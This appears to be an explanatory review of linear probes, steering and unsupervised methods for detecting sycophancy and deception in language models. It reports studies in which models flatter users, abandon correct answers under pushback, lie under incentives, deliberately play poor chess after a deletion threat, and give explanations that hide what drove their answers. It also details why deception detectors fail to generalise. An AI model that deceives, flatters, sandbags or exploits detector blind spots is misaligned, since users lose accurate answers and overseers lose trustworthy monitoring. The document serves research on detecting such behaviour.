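# Probes and steering as remedies for sycophancy and deception in language models

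## What internal remedies are and what they were meant to avoid

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Developers mostly try to reduce sycophancy and outright dishonesty by having people or other models judge a chatbot's answers, then training the chatbot on those judgements. Internal remedies instead work with the numbers that a model computes while it produces an answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether the answer is sycophantic or a lie. *Steering* changes the numbers while the model runs, to try to change the answer. Both can act on a bad answer that no human judge has noticed, so how useful they are depends on how badly ordinary ratings fail.

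### Why ratings reward agreement

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users.

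Raters do favor answers that agree with the user, though less than is usually suggested. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings in terms of 23 features, including truthfulness, and then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the same source and two others. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the source that Sharma's team had used, 8.6 in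 votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. This gap was often largest where the user was right, in which case agreement is not a fault. On invalid moral claims, it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable answer. So some raters reward flattery on some subjects, and much depends on who they are and what the developer asks of them.

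A small lean can still do damage, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. Take a question in which the user states a false belief. Write p for the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before training, and β for how hard training pushes towards reward. For light training, the change in that share is approximately

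β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of endorsing answers − average reward of correcting answers).

The last factor alone decides whether sycophancy rises or falls. The middle factor is 0.25 for a model that endorses the error half the time and about 0.02 for one that endorses it one time in fifty, so a bias in the ratings does the most harm when the model was already undecided. Under heavy training the average becomes unreliable, since a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the result. To find out how often the reward favours endorsement, the three researchers took factual questions that each included a user's mistake, sampled 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy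 rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

The obvious fix is to have raters mark down sycophantic answers, but this works only to the extent that they can recognize the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers two answers, one correcting a common misconception and the other persuasively endorsing it, and didn't let them look anything up. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

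Questions about personal advice don't even have an answer to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. Stanford's account of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), reports that participants called the sycophantic and critical systems objective at the same rate. The wording of the replies may explain part of this. One user asked whether it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the reply called the conduct "unconventional" and attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The participants were users, not trained raters, but some of the ratings used to train chatbots come from users.

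Hiring more raters helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who rate under the same conditions can share a bias, and checking whether they agree will not remove it.

Some researchers also claim that training makes errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that after RLHF, people working under time pressure approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. Those figures deserve little weight. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions no longer had a determinable answer, and that the reward model was never given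 the stories. When they repaired one setting and re-ran it without human judges, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72%. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but it remains unclear how much that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long. These lists are the model's *activations*. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a *direction* in that space is a particular weighting of the numbers. Internal remedies rest on the working assumption that a property such as honesty or agreement varies along a direction, so that a weighted sum of the activations can measure it.

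A linear probe is exactly such a weighted sum. In the form that Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, use,

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the answer is sycophantic. To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations from answers with known labels and adjusts w and b until the sycophantic answers get a high p and the others a low one. The language model stays frozen. Researchers seldom know in advance at what depth the signal is strongest, so they try several. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a work on detecting sabotage and deception, fits probes at six layers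 between 30 and 90% of the way through the model.

The weights w are a direction, the one along which p increases fastest. A cruder method, the difference of means, finds a direction without any fitting by subtracting the average activations over the honest answers from the average over the sycophantic ones. Genadi and colleagues preferred the probe because its accuracy on examples held back from the fitting suggests where in the model to intervene, whereas with a difference of means one has to intervene to find out. Both methods need two labelled groups of answers.

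A single direction may also be too few to capture deception or sycophancy. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes them with low-dimensional subspaces, each made up of a few directions, and reports that probes restricted to the leading directions generalize better to new datasets than probes on the raw activations.

An example with two-number activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (5, 6) for answers that agree with a mistaken user and (2, 2) for answers that correct the user. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new answer has the activation h = (4, 3), its reading along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, nearly midway between the two groups' average readings of 7.8 and 2.8. A probe with w = v and b = −5.3, which puts the boundary exactly midway, gives p = 0.38.

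Steering can subtract a fixed amount of v from the activation, or remove the direction by subtracting v times the current reading.

| Step | Activation | Reading along v | Probe's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave h alone | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| Subtract 2v | (2.8, 1.4) | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Remove the direction (subtract 4.8v) | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 | 0.005 |

Both operations change the activation only along v. The reading along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), for instance, is 1.4 in every row. The correcting answers in this example average 2.8 along v, so a reading of zero does not indicate honesty. Removal has pushed the activation well past those answers, into a region where the model may never have operated.

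Results in real models are correspondingly uneven. *One Bias After Another* (2026) takes a direction that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement, and removes it from several reward models. It then measures how often a reward model that was right switches to the user's wrong suggestion. This rate fell from 54.5% to 30.2% for one small model on one benchmark, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for a larger model on a set of mathematics problems.

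### Scoring a detector

Using a probe as an alarm requires a threshold score above which an answer is flagged. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad answers that the alarm flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good answers that it flags. Suppose three bad answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.55 flags two of the three bad answers and neither good one. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all three bad answers but also one of the two good ones.

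AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random bad answer scores above a random good one. In the example, the bad answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Values below 0.5 mean that the detector ranks answers in the wrong order more often than not. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites 0.374 for models instructed to deceive. It suggests that if the true answer was also the prescribed answer in every example used to fit the probe, the probe may have learned to follow the prescribed answer, which differs from the true one in a deceptive setting.

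### Sycophancy, lies and deception

One direction does not cover every kind of dishonesty, because the kinds differ. A *lie* is an assertion that the model represents as false. *Deception* is broader and includes misleading someone with true statements, as when a software agent reports that every test it ran passed but omits that it skipped the hard ones. A probe for falsehood would miss this deception because the report contains only true statements.

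Sycophancy overlaps with both but is not the same as either. A model that praises a user's bad poem may have no internal assessment of the poem. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told they did what was right for them. This reply flatters the user while contradicting their literal claim, so a probe for agreement could easily miss it. Such a probe would also flag many harmless answers, because agreement counts as sycophancy only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues build this into their definition, which multiplies a measure of agreement by a marker for whether the user's belief is false, and someone has to supply that marker.

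Genadi and colleagues study what is probably the form of sycophancy closest to lying. The model gives a correct answer, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong one. Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, did this on 40.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The direction they found for this behaviour overlaps little with the "truthful" directions of earlier work. The two may still share a mechanism, since estimates of a single property from different data can also diverge. But the small overlap is reason enough to test a lie detector on sycophancy before expecting it to work there.

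### Where someone must still recognise a failure

A remedy can need a person, or a model standing in for one, to recognise bad answers while it is being built, tested or used. Training on ratings needs this during use, because a sycophantic answer that the rater likes earns a reward. Internal remedies remove the need during use by design, because a probe computes its score whether or not anyone reads the answer. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) subtracts a probe's sycophancy score from the reward, with the stated aim of discouraging bad behaviour "without requiring users to notice and penalize" it. The remedy then relies on the score to identify bad answers, as training on ratings relies on the rater. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement is noisy, and that a model in training may come to exploit its errors.

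It is less clear whether building a probe requires *caught failures*, meaning bad answers from ordinary use or training that an evaluator recognised as bad. Papadatos and Freedman fitted their probe on four data sets of answers labelled for sycophancy. Such labels need not come from caught failures. A researcher can plant a wrong belief in a question with a known right answer, or instruct a model to lie, and the label follows from the set-up. These *constructed examples* remove the need to catch failures, provided they resemble the failures that matter.

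Testing a probe raises the same difficulty, because calculating an AUROC requires labels. Papadatos and Freedman had GPT-4 judge whether a model's comments on a poem grew warmer when the user said they liked it, which works because the experimenters controlled what the user said. But performance on constructed examples may not carry over to behaviour that emerges in training. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code at a hidden signal. On the misleading answers that had emerged from their own RLHF, it did no better than chance. The faults in their training set-up also make this result hard to interpret, because a model that never saw the relevant part of a story may have had no right answer in its activations for a probe to find. A cleaner test would need a model that learned to give misleading answers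 in ordinary training, and an evaluator who could tell which answers those were.

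## Collecting labelled examples of sycophancy and lying

A probe needs labelled answers, which can come from failures that someone has caught or from examples that researchers construct. Researchers mainly construct examples by telling a model to be honest in one run and to lie in another, or by asking it questions with known answers while a user states a wrong belief. Both methods require researchers to know the truth in the constructed cases, and both assume that the same signal appears in cases where nobody knows the truth.

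### Caught failures

Ordinary use produces recognised failures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to a study that found high rates of sycophantic messages in chatbot logs from psychologically harmed users. But a grader who labels such a message has to know more than the log shows. If a user says that Bishkek is in Germany and the model agrees, the grader must know that Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan to mark the answer wrong. To call the answer sycophantic, the grader must also know that the model would have answered correctly if the user had stated no view, and to call it a lie, that the model represented the claim as false. A log rarely shows either of these, because it holds only one version of the conversation.

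How well annotators agree depends on what they have to decide. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three annotators judged whether a model's final answer was sycophantic, and their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they had to name the kind of drift in the model's reasoning, pairwise agreement fell to 0.35–0.46. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators used a written rubric to label 48 conversations and reached 0.67 on a similar scale. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts consistently recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagree about many other possible cases.

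Judge models make labelling cheaper, but they can disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) used several of them to label the same answers from a small model. DeepSeek labelled 6.67% of the answers sycophantic and GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30%, apparently because they treated hedged answers differently. If an answer neither endorses nor refutes a false premise, one judge may consider it harmless while another counts it as partial agreement. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) similarly reports that judges of AI tutors disagreed most about replies that mixed empathy, hedging and correction.

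Failures caught by evaluators are also poor training data for probes, because they leave out the failures evaluators missed. If evaluators catch blunt flattery but overlook subtle flattery, the subtle examples get labelled good, and the probe is trained to classify them that way.

### Telling the model to lie

Researchers can label examples by the instruction the model received, so nobody has to judge its answers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a design from the evaluation group Apollo Research on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They took 306 true facts and cut the last five words off each, leaving fragments such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They then presented each fragment as the start of the model's own reply, once after a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation)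 describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. The probe received activations only from the fragment, because the system prompt contains the label and would have made the task trivial. The fragments are identical in both conditions, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction. The hope is that this difference reflects an intention to finish the sentence falsely.

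The builder needs only a list of true statements and doesn't have to catch any lies, because the model never tells one.

The wording of the instructions affects a probe's performance far more than the choice of facts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens whose activations they averaged. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers for Gemma. But the facts explained little even though the researchers tried twelve sets, ranging from simple comparisons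 to chains of inference.

They then had Claude write 16 pairs of instructions, each aimed at one type of deception. The pair for concealment, for example, tells the model either to be transparent about the basis for its claims or to hide how it knows things. Across ten test sets of honest and deceptive answers, a standard pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797. This figure is an upper bound, since the researchers chose each pair by its score on that same set. Choosing a pair in advance is less reliable. The pair that scored best on one half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic examples of a known type of deception, the matching probe outperformed the standard one in 12 of 16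 cases.

The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on questions in which a role gave the model a reason to lie about well-known facts. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson answering a question about the 737 MAX, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe was responding to the model's departure from its role, which required it to protect the company. Probes they fitted on part of each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So either the activations held a strong signal that the instructed examples did not capture, or the test sets had their own surface cues.

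von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more direct evidence that probes can learn obedience in place of honesty. They wrote questions to which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it: the prompt asked for square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]" as the sum of 7 and 6. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes that they tested scored below chance. They then changed the training data. To ordinary true and false statements they added questions on which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, and they labelled each answer by its factual correctness alone. A linear probe fitted to this mixture scored 0.976 at separating true from false answers placed under the same role-play prompt. A probe fitted to standard honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.438.

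Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested whether probes fitted on instructed deception also detect uninstructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. One set of prompts told the model to deceive, another only gave it an incentive to, and a judge model labelled the replies. A probe fitted on instructed deception, at the best token position, classified the uninstructed replies with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive replies) of 89.3%. A probe fitted on uninstructed deception reached 93.4% on the same replies and 98.0% on the instructed ones. The four-point loss is modest, but it applies only to detecting whether a reply was deceptive. Probes fitted on instructed examples to tell fabrication from omission correctly identified just 16% of the uninstructed fabrications. The scenarios were also synthetic, so the result only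 shows that probes transfer from one staged setting to another.

### Asking questions with a known answer

For sycophancy, the usual construction is a question with a known answer and a user who gets it wrong. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort replies by whether the model agrees with the user and whether it is right. With the question "What is 18 − 12?", the possibilities are these:

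| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model agrees** | User says 6, model says 6: genuine agreement | User says 5, model says 5: sycophantic agreement |
| **Model disagrees** | User says 5, model says 6: correct disagreement | User says 6, model says 5: incorrect disagreement |

Dataset builders keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They must therefore know the right answer to each question. A program can then label the examples by comparing answers.

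The good examples have to include genuine agreement, or the probe may learn to detect agreement rather than sycophancy. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model represents the two differently by then, but finding where they diverge requires data containing both. Bajwa and Poesio, who drew on the same collection, made genuine agreements 29% of their good examples.

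Those examples use ready-made replies, but in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had the model produce its own. They first asked science questions on their own, then repeated them with an invented user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and biography, but in which the user named a different answer and the model kept its original one. Probes fitted on true and false statements of five other kinds, from definitions to ethics, carried over well from one kind to another but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies, so general examples of truth and falsehood are a poor substitute for staged sycophancy. A probe fitted on all the examples together, including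 the sycophantic lies, did well on every kind.

It is harder to find out whether staged sycophancy is a good substitute for sycophancy on questions that nobody can check, because a known-answer test can't include such questions. Expert labels on a small share of hard cases would give some evidence.

The same construction works for lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 examples, each with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. The procedure also asks about the fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model reduces each reply to a position on the fact, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral replies conflict, the benchmark records "no belief" and doesn't count the example as a lie. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated labels 86.4% of the time.

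This procedure assumes that the model holds the same belief under pressure as it did when asked neutrally, and that it is trying to mislead someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt both assumptions. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether his documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply read like a passage from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and unflinching gaze before assuring the President that all was well, which suggests the model was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, and Gemini maintained this so persistently that the researchers think the prompt had changed its belief. They allow that detectors fitted on role-play might still work on real strategic deception,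 but argue that nobody can confirm this without reliably labelled examples of such deception.

### Answer changes that are not sycophancy

Smith and colleagues leave sycophancy out of their critique, arguing that it "can readily be measured through behavioural indicators". The usual indicator, a change of answer after the user objects, is noisier than they suggest.

Models also change their answers for no apparent reason. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven commercial models and compared each with a copy from which they had deleted the user's objection. They measure the effect of an objection as

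(share of answers that change with the objection) − (share that change without it).

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed up to 26% of its answers when merely asked again. Suppose that 30 answers in 100 change with the objection and 10 in 100 change without it. The objection then accounts for 20 points, and a researcher who labels all 30 changes as sycophantic has labelled about ten too many. Subtracting the 10 corrects the rate but does not show which examples are mislabelled. To exclude those, the researcher has to run each question several times with and without the objection and keep the questions on which it makes a clear difference.

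The noise is hard to filter out without losing good examples. On questions of everyday morality, a mildly worded opposing opinion moved the models' verdicts about 40 points more when their repeated answers had been divided than when they had been unanimous. Dropping the uncertain questions gives cleaner labels but removes the cases where pressure works best. Some sycophancy would remain, because in the most affected models there were so many unanimous questions that they still accounted for about half of the total effect.

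The form of the objection also matters. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation between how far models yielded to a user who stated the opposite view and how far they yielded to one who only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points in one case and 4.7 in the other. This may be because the two kinds of objection act through different parts of the model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a stated opinion acts through one set of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and a bare "Are you sure?" acts through another. A probe fitted on examples of stated opinions may therefore fail to detect when a model yields to simple doubt.

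Small changes to a template can change the labels substantially. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark of scripted objections, in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. Adding the user's preferred answer to an objection raised the share of replies that agreed with the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question raised one model's rate of giving in to the objection by 19.0 points and lowered another's by 7.8 points.

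### Fine-tuned lie detectors and new kinds of lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to combine these methods, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Earlier detectors might have failed because they were trained on lies the models hadn't written themselves, so the researchers collected lies that models told in their own words. They first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role that called for a falsehood, and treated a contradiction between the two answers as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then checked each candidate against the true answer.

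The dataset contains roughly 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and eight families of models. Some settings have the model contradict facts that it states correctly elsewhere, agree with a mistaken user or stay in a role. Others have it hide an ability. In a chess setting, for example, the model is told it will be deleted if it plays too well, and it picks a poor move and then defends it. In another setting, the model sees sample questions with a star beside each right answer, then a question with a star beside a wrong one. If it picks the starred option and justifies the choice without mentioning the star, its explanation counts as a lie.

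GPT-5's check changed about 25% of the original labels, mostly those for sycophancy and for what the researchers call self-sycophancy, where 46% of the labels proved unstable. The researchers had originally counted any change towards the user's view as sycophantic, even a random one. The self-sycophancy labels may have been unstable partly because the term is defined in two ways. The main text defines it as judging a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, while the instructions to the judge define it as defending earlier answers against the evidence. The corrected labels aren't certain either. One person checked GPT-5's verdicts on about ten examples in each of seven categories, which didn't include self-sycophancy. The two agreed on all ten sycophancy examples, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true agreement rate of around 75%.

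Hopkins and colleagues used these data to fine-tune language models as lie detectors, not to train probes. Their versions of Gemma 3 read a transcript and answered whether the assistant had lied. Half of the lie types were used for training and the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but on new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Combining more data sets didn't help. Detectors did sometimes work on related types. One trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII text also worked on deliberately poor chess, where the model likewise pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

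The researchers offer three explanations. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If a star determined its choice and the model then built an explanation from the question alone, it has concealed nothing, and no training can teach it to report what it can't detect. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. An unsure model may switch answers because of how the user framed the question, without aiming to mislead, and the researchers cite the instability of the self-sycophancy labels as support. Third, a role may change what the model believes, so that a detector trained on the contradiction learns to detect a change of context. In each case, a detector can score well on familiar types by learning their surface features.

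The model's lack of self-access is a smaller obstacle for a probe, which doesn't rely on the model's reports. If the star affected the answer, it must have affected the activations somewhere. Reflexes and changed beliefs are faults in the labels, so they would also affect a probe fitted on the same examples. Hopkins and colleagues did not test a probe, but they note that methods based on internal representations might generalize better and have generalization problems of their own.

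### Matching the examples to the target

No source of labels suits every target, and a builder who starts from the failure to be detected can often rule some out.

| Failure to detect | Examples to start from | What the builder must know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | Honest and deceptive instructions, worded for the type of lie | A list of true statements | The probe detects obedience |
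| Giving in on factual questions | Known answers with right and wrong users | The right answer and the model's unpressured answer | Random changes count as sycophancy |
| Lying because of an incentive | The same question asked neutrally and under pressure | The truth, and whether the model's neutral answers are consistent | The prompt changes the belief, or the model is playing a part |
| Flattery and poor personal advice | Real conversations labelled by experts | What an honest reply would have been | Graders disagree or are themselves flattered |

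Caught failures are hardest to replace in the last row, because personal advice has no answer key. Unwarranted praise is an exception, because a dataset builder can insert it into a reply, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did.

Researchers can often spot bad labels before fitting a probe. One sign is that the prompt alone predicts the label. In the role-play data of von Klinski and colleagues, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed a neutral one, so they built a second version with true and false answers under the same prompt. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.862 on the first version and 0.438 on the second.

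Labels can also contradict each other. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, marked 11.6% of answers to factual questions as both correct and in agreement with the misconception. One such answer said that camels' humps mainly store fat and that it is a misconception that they store water. A builder can count these contradictions automatically and use a second judge to find out whether the answers or the first judge caused them.

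The labels may also reflect tone. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses replies written at seven levels of sycophancy. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 4 on several traits. Scores for overt flattery rose across the whole range. The average score for conformity with the user's belief never exceeded 1.68, and it was lower at the two most sycophantic levels than at the middle ones. A probe fitted on those levels would probably detect gushing replies well but miss replies that endorse a false belief in a neutral tone.

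## Finding directions without labelled failures

Some methods come close to finding a direction for truth or sycophancy without anyone labelling answers as true or sycophantic, which would reduce labelling problems. Contrast-consistent search uses the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Persona vectors use a model's ability to play a role, and natural language autoencoders use a second model to describe activations in words. None of these methods requires examples of failures that people have already caught. But people still choose the examples, describe the trait or interpret the result, and their mistakes are harder to notice without labels to check against.

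### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations from this fact alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of it, x+ ending in "Yes" and x− ending in "No". The activations for the two versions differ in the last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. They then fit a linear probe p, which gives each version a probability of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

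[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
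| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, although one means "yes" and the other "no". So the method can sort questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires knowing the right answers. They also describe a way to choose between the two that could, in principle, work without labels.

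Averaged over ten data sets and five models, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. Another test put a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search stayed above 82%. The probe seemed to recover correct answers even when the model's own answers were wrong, but the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model's behaviour. Burns and colleagues did not test the method on a model that was lying.

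### Somebody else's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no special connection to truth. A probe reaches the lowest possible loss if it tracks any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Such a probe gives p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, so both terms of the loss are zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that fitting would find it. In practice, the direction found depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

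To see what probes learn when something other than the answer is prominent, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them had learned to distinguish the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

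Their next distraction was closer to sycophancy. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This is a serious problem for detecting sycophancy, because conversations usually include the user's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the probe may simply have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a model tuned to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt emphatically repeated the opinion several times.

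In a third experiment, nobody stated an opinion. The prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new questions about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answer. Simpler unsupervised methods (which use no labels) mostly stayed accurate.

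According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also showed that using labels doesn't solve the problem. Probes trained on labelled true and false statements were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60%.

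Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a stricter consistency rule would help, because a model that can simulate other people will also represent their beliefs, which can be just as consistent as its own.

Later work has explained part of the problem but not removed it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) fitted probes with one term of the loss at a time. On three sets of simple statements, the second term alone gave average accuracies of 96 to 100%, while the first term, which encodes the logic, gave only 64 to 70%. The second term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most, and in well-made pairs truth is often such a direction. Their version looks for directions in which the two activations cancel out, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction. It has an exact solution, so it does not depend on random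 starting weights, and it can reveal that a data set contains more than one contrasting property. The method still requires somebody to construct pairs that differ mainly in truth. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, notes that the original method likewise needs data sets with clear positive and negative cases.

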